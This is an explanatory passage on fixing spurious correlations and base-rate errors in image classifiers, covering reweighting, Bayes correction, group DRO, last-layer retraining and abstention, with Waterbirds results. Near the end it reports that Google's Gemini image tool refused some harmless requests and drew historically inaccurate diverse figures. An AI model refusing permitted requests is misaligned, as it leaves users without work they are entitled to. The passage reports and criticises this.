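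Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, made versions of Waterbirds with different numbers of exceptions, meaning birds on the "wrong" background. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4 percent with no exceptions in the training set, 73.8 percent when 5 percent of the pictures were exceptions, and 91.9 percent when half were. The first few exceptions helped far more per picture than later ones, so a developer may not need to wait for a perfectly balanced collection.

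Finding the missing pictures takes work, because somebody has to realise that there are no waterbirds on land and then photograph some or pay for them. A program can sometimes make them instead. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives existing birds new backgrounds. When the training set had no exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background, its worst-group accuracy was 13.1 percentage points higher than that of the next-best method. But the Waterbirds dataset was itself made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so it is about as favourable a test as this method could have. Swapping backgrounds also can't supply an animal that is missing altogether, or a bridegroom in clothes that the collection doesn't contain.

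### Giving rare pictures more weight

A developer who can't get more pictures can make better use of the rare ones. Reweighting multiplies the penalty for each mistake by a weight, usually:

weight of a picture = 1 / its group's share of the training set

In Waterbirds, misclassifying a waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as misclassifying a landbird on land. Resampling has much the same effect by using the rare pictures more often or leaving out common ones.

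Sagawa and colleagues used reweighting to raise worst-group accuracy from 63.7 to 88.0 percent. Average accuracy fell from 97.0 to 95.1 percent, because the model could no longer rely so heavily on the background, which usually indicates the correct answer.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, discarded pictures until every group was the same size as the smallest. This left 224 of the 4,795 pictures in Waterbirds, but accuracy on the worst-performing group was still 89.1 percent. Each pass through the data took 5 minutes, compared with 39 for ordinary training. However, the models had already been trained on ImageNet, so they didn't have to learn what a bird looks like from those 224 pictures.

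Reweighting can also fail. Sagawa and colleagues found that it lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4 to 64.8 percent on a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, apparently by overemphasising the rarest group at the expense of others. Reweighting also adds no information, so a model trained repeatedly on the same 56 birds may memorise them.

The choice of pictures matters as well as the number. *Mind the Tail* (2026) tests ways to choose a subset of the Waterbirds training pictures. A random subset gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3 percent, and a random subset with more exceptions gave 63.7 percent. Choosing the hardest pictures while keeping the second subset's group shares lowered accuracy to 52.2 percent. The paper's own method, which selects for a wide range of visual features, did better than all three.

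### Correcting the answer for the true base rate

It is also possible to leave the training set and the model alone and correct the answer. If giraffes look the same in training and in use, and only their base rate differs, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

corrected odds = model's odds × (base-rate odds in use / base-rate odds in training)

If a model is trained on COCO and its users photograph a giraffe in one of every 10,000 pictures, the ratio is 0.0001 / 0.022, so the correction multiplies the odds of a giraffe by about 0.0045. For the dappled tree trunk, this lowers the odds from 1.32 to 0.006 and the probability from 57 percent to 0.6 percent.

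The correction doesn't change the answer for a sharp photograph of a giraffe's head. With more than two classes, the developer multiplies each class's percentage by the ratio of that class's share in use to its share in training, then rescales the results to add up to 100.

The correction takes one line of code and no retraining. It also lets the Norwegian phone company train its detector on equal numbers of pictures with and without giraffes, then multiply the odds by 0.0001 to match its users' albums. Wang and Russakovsky made a similar correction when they adjusted how readily a model answered "man".

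The correction also makes the model miss some real giraffes. In the earlier example of a million uploaded pictures, it removes 9,999 false reports but also 60 correct ones, of giraffes that the model could detect only as a dappled pattern. That is worthwhile for a photo album but might not be for someone searching for the last few animals of a species.

The formula also assumes the model's percentages are right for the training set. If an overconfident model gives the tree trunk a 99.9 percent chance of being a giraffe instead of 57 percent, the corrected probability is 82 percent, so the trunk is still labeled a giraffe.

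### Estimating the true rate without labels

The correction requires the base rate where the model is used, which the developer may not know. Even an inaccurate model can help estimate that rate from unlabelled pictures, as long as the developer knows how often it makes mistakes.

A model's reports of squirrels are a mixture of correct ones and false alarms. The hit rate is the share of squirrel pictures in which the model reports a squirrel, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other pictures in which it does so. Then:

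share of pictures with a report = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging gives:

true rate = (share with a report − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the model has a hit rate of 40 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent on labelled pictures kept back from training. It then reports squirrels in 295 of 10,000 park photographs, or 2.95 percent. The estimated share of park photographs that contain squirrels is (2.95 − 1) / (40 − 1) = 0.05, or 5 percent, even though the model missed most of the squirrels and nobody labelled the park photographs.

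The method works badly for very rare things. Suppose a giraffe detector has a hit rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. In 10,000 pictures with no giraffes, it would report about 100 giraffes. If one of the pictures contained a giraffe, it would report about 101. Chance alone can move that number by 20 in either direction, so we can't tell from the reports whether there is one giraffe in the 10,000 pictures or none.

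The correction can also go badly wrong when the pictures themselves look different from COCO's. If users photograph more woodland than COCO's photographers did, the false-alarm rate in use might be 3 percent instead of 1. The formula would count the extra false alarms as giraffes and estimate that 3.4 percent of pictures contain one. That is higher than COCO's 2.15 percent, so the correction would raise the odds of a giraffe and produce even more phantoms.

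A developer can detect the skew by labelling a small random sample of users' pictures. If 3.4 percent of the pictures really contained a giraffe, a sample of 400 would have about 14. A developer who found none would know that the 3.4 percent estimate was too high.

### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training can neglect a small group because it minimises the average penalty. Sagawa and colleagues instead tried to minimise the penalty of whichever group was doing worst:

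penalty to minimise = the largest of the groups' average penalties

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, gives each group a weight and raises that weight during training when the group's penalty is high. Reweighting, by contrast, fixes the weights in advance according to group size.

At first, group DRO helped only a little. A large model can memorise every training picture, and once it gets them all right, no group's accuracy is left to improve. On new pictures, worst-group accuracy was 76.9 percent, compared with 60.0 percent for ordinary training. Group DRO worked much better when the researchers prevented memorisation by stopping training early or keeping the model's adjustable values small. With the best settings, worst-group accuracy rose to 91.4 percent, while average accuracy fell from 97.0 to 93.5 percent.

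Idrissi and colleagues then compared it with simpler methods. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in percent.

| Training method | Sagawa and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7 | 85.5 |
| Reweighted groups | 88.0 | 87.6 |
| Groups cut to equal size | – | 89.1 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 87.1 |

In the later study, the three remedies performed too similarly to rank. Even ordinary training did nearly as well, probably because the researchers searched more widely for good settings. But Group DRO still clearly beat the simple methods on the task about contradictory sentences, scoring 78.0 percent when they scored at most 69.6 percent.

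How the researchers chose between versions of a model mattered more. When they picked the version with the highest average accuracy instead of the one with the highest accuracy on its worst group, results across their four tests fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A developer therefore needs a set of test pictures with group labels even if the training pictures have none.

Kirichenko and colleagues found a method that takes even less work. They put the birds on a plain grey background and tested ordinary models on them. One model had been trained on images with no exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background. It had scored 38.4 percent for its worst group, but scored 94 percent on the grey background. It had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much influence on its answer.

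A model's last layer combines the features that earlier layers detected into a score for each class. Retraining only that layer on a small dataset with equally sized groups can reduce the influence of the background, and it takes minutes even for a large model. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports that this raised accuracy on the worst-performing Waterbirds group from 72.86 to 92.55 percent.

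The same paper tried the method on photographs of skin lesions, where the misleading sign was a patch in some of the pictures. For lesions without a patch, accuracy rose from 64.38 to 85.84 percent on malignant ones but dropped substantially on benign ones. In a clinic, that would mean detecting more cancers but also giving more healthy people a false alarm.

Last-layer retraining, which takes little compute, still does better overall than group DRO in more recent comparisons. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) includes results for both methods on three benchmarks. On one, their accuracy for the worst-off group was about the same (92.3 percent for last-layer retraining and 91.6 percent for group DRO). On the other two, last-layer retraining was about 6 and 11 points more accurate for that group.

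But group DRO and last-layer retraining both need some exceptions to learn from. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 82.2 to 27.6 percent when the training set had no birds on the wrong background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) did not test last-layer retraining without exceptions because earlier work had shown that it fails in that case. The paper's own method starts from a vision-language model and trains it to represent a picture's subject independently of the background. This method kept worst-group accuracy above 90 percent with no exceptions in the training set.

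A developer also has to name the groups in advance, and they may not be the ones that matter. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) gave the rare Waterbirds groups a different mix of species in the test than in training. Most methods became noticeably less accurate for the worst group. A detector trained to do as well on "waterbirds on land" as on the other groups could still fail on one species of duck.

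### Letting the model answer "nothing here"

Adding an "empty" class to a classifier, or letting it reject every class, works well only if its training data includes pictures without the object that are as varied as the pictures users will send.

Torralba and Efros tested how well six datasets represented things that aren't cars. They trained a car detector on each dataset's own cars and non-cars, then tested it on that dataset's cars mixed with non-cars from all six. For three of the datasets, performance dropped by about 20 percent, which suggests that the detector was mistaking unfamiliar objects for cars. Images without cars are easy to collect, but no dataset can include every kind of thing that isn't a car.

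Another option is abstention, where the model gives no answer when its best score is too low. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 pictures wrong. Its developer has it decline the 200 pictures with the lowest scores, 60 of which it would have gotten wrong. The model now makes 40 mistakes in 800 answers, so its error rate falls from 10 to 5 percent, but users also lose 140 correct answers.

Low scores don't reliably identify empty pictures, however. The 84 percent score for "giraffe" that the classifier gave bare rocks would pass an 80 percent threshold. Abstention can also affect groups unequally. If a model gives low scores to most pictures of Indian bridegrooms, it will decline to label many of them. That is better than labelling them as chain mail, but the model still doesn't work for those pictures.

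### When a correction goes too far

Correcting too strongly can produce the opposite error. In one version of group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues gave small groups extra priority. At a moderate setting, the model was about equally accurate on all four Waterbirds groups. Doubling that setting raised accuracy for waterbirds on land but lowered it for landbirds on land.

The best-known case of overcorrection involved the image generator that Google added to its Gemini chatbot in February 2024. According to the technology site MobileSyrup, the generator drew racially diverse groups when users asked for Nazi-era German soldiers, and drew some of the American Founding Fathers as non-white. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported on February 22 that the company had paused the feature.

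Raghavan (2024), a Google executive, explained the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since its users live all over the world and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests, a drawback similar to that of abstention.

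According to Raghavan's explanation, the fault was in the tuning, not the training pictures. More or better pictures wouldn't fix a generator whose tuning, or an instruction added to every request, called for variety regardless of the subject. Such a generator could learn from thousands of accurate portraits of the Founding Fathers and still draw them wrongly.

The correction had a reasonable aim, since Stable Diffusion drew almost only men when asked for a lawyer. But Google was wrong to apply it to requests that already determined who should be in the picture. Testing the feature only on requests such as "someone walking a dog" would have made the tuning look successful. The developers also needed to test it on requests where varying the people would be a mistake.
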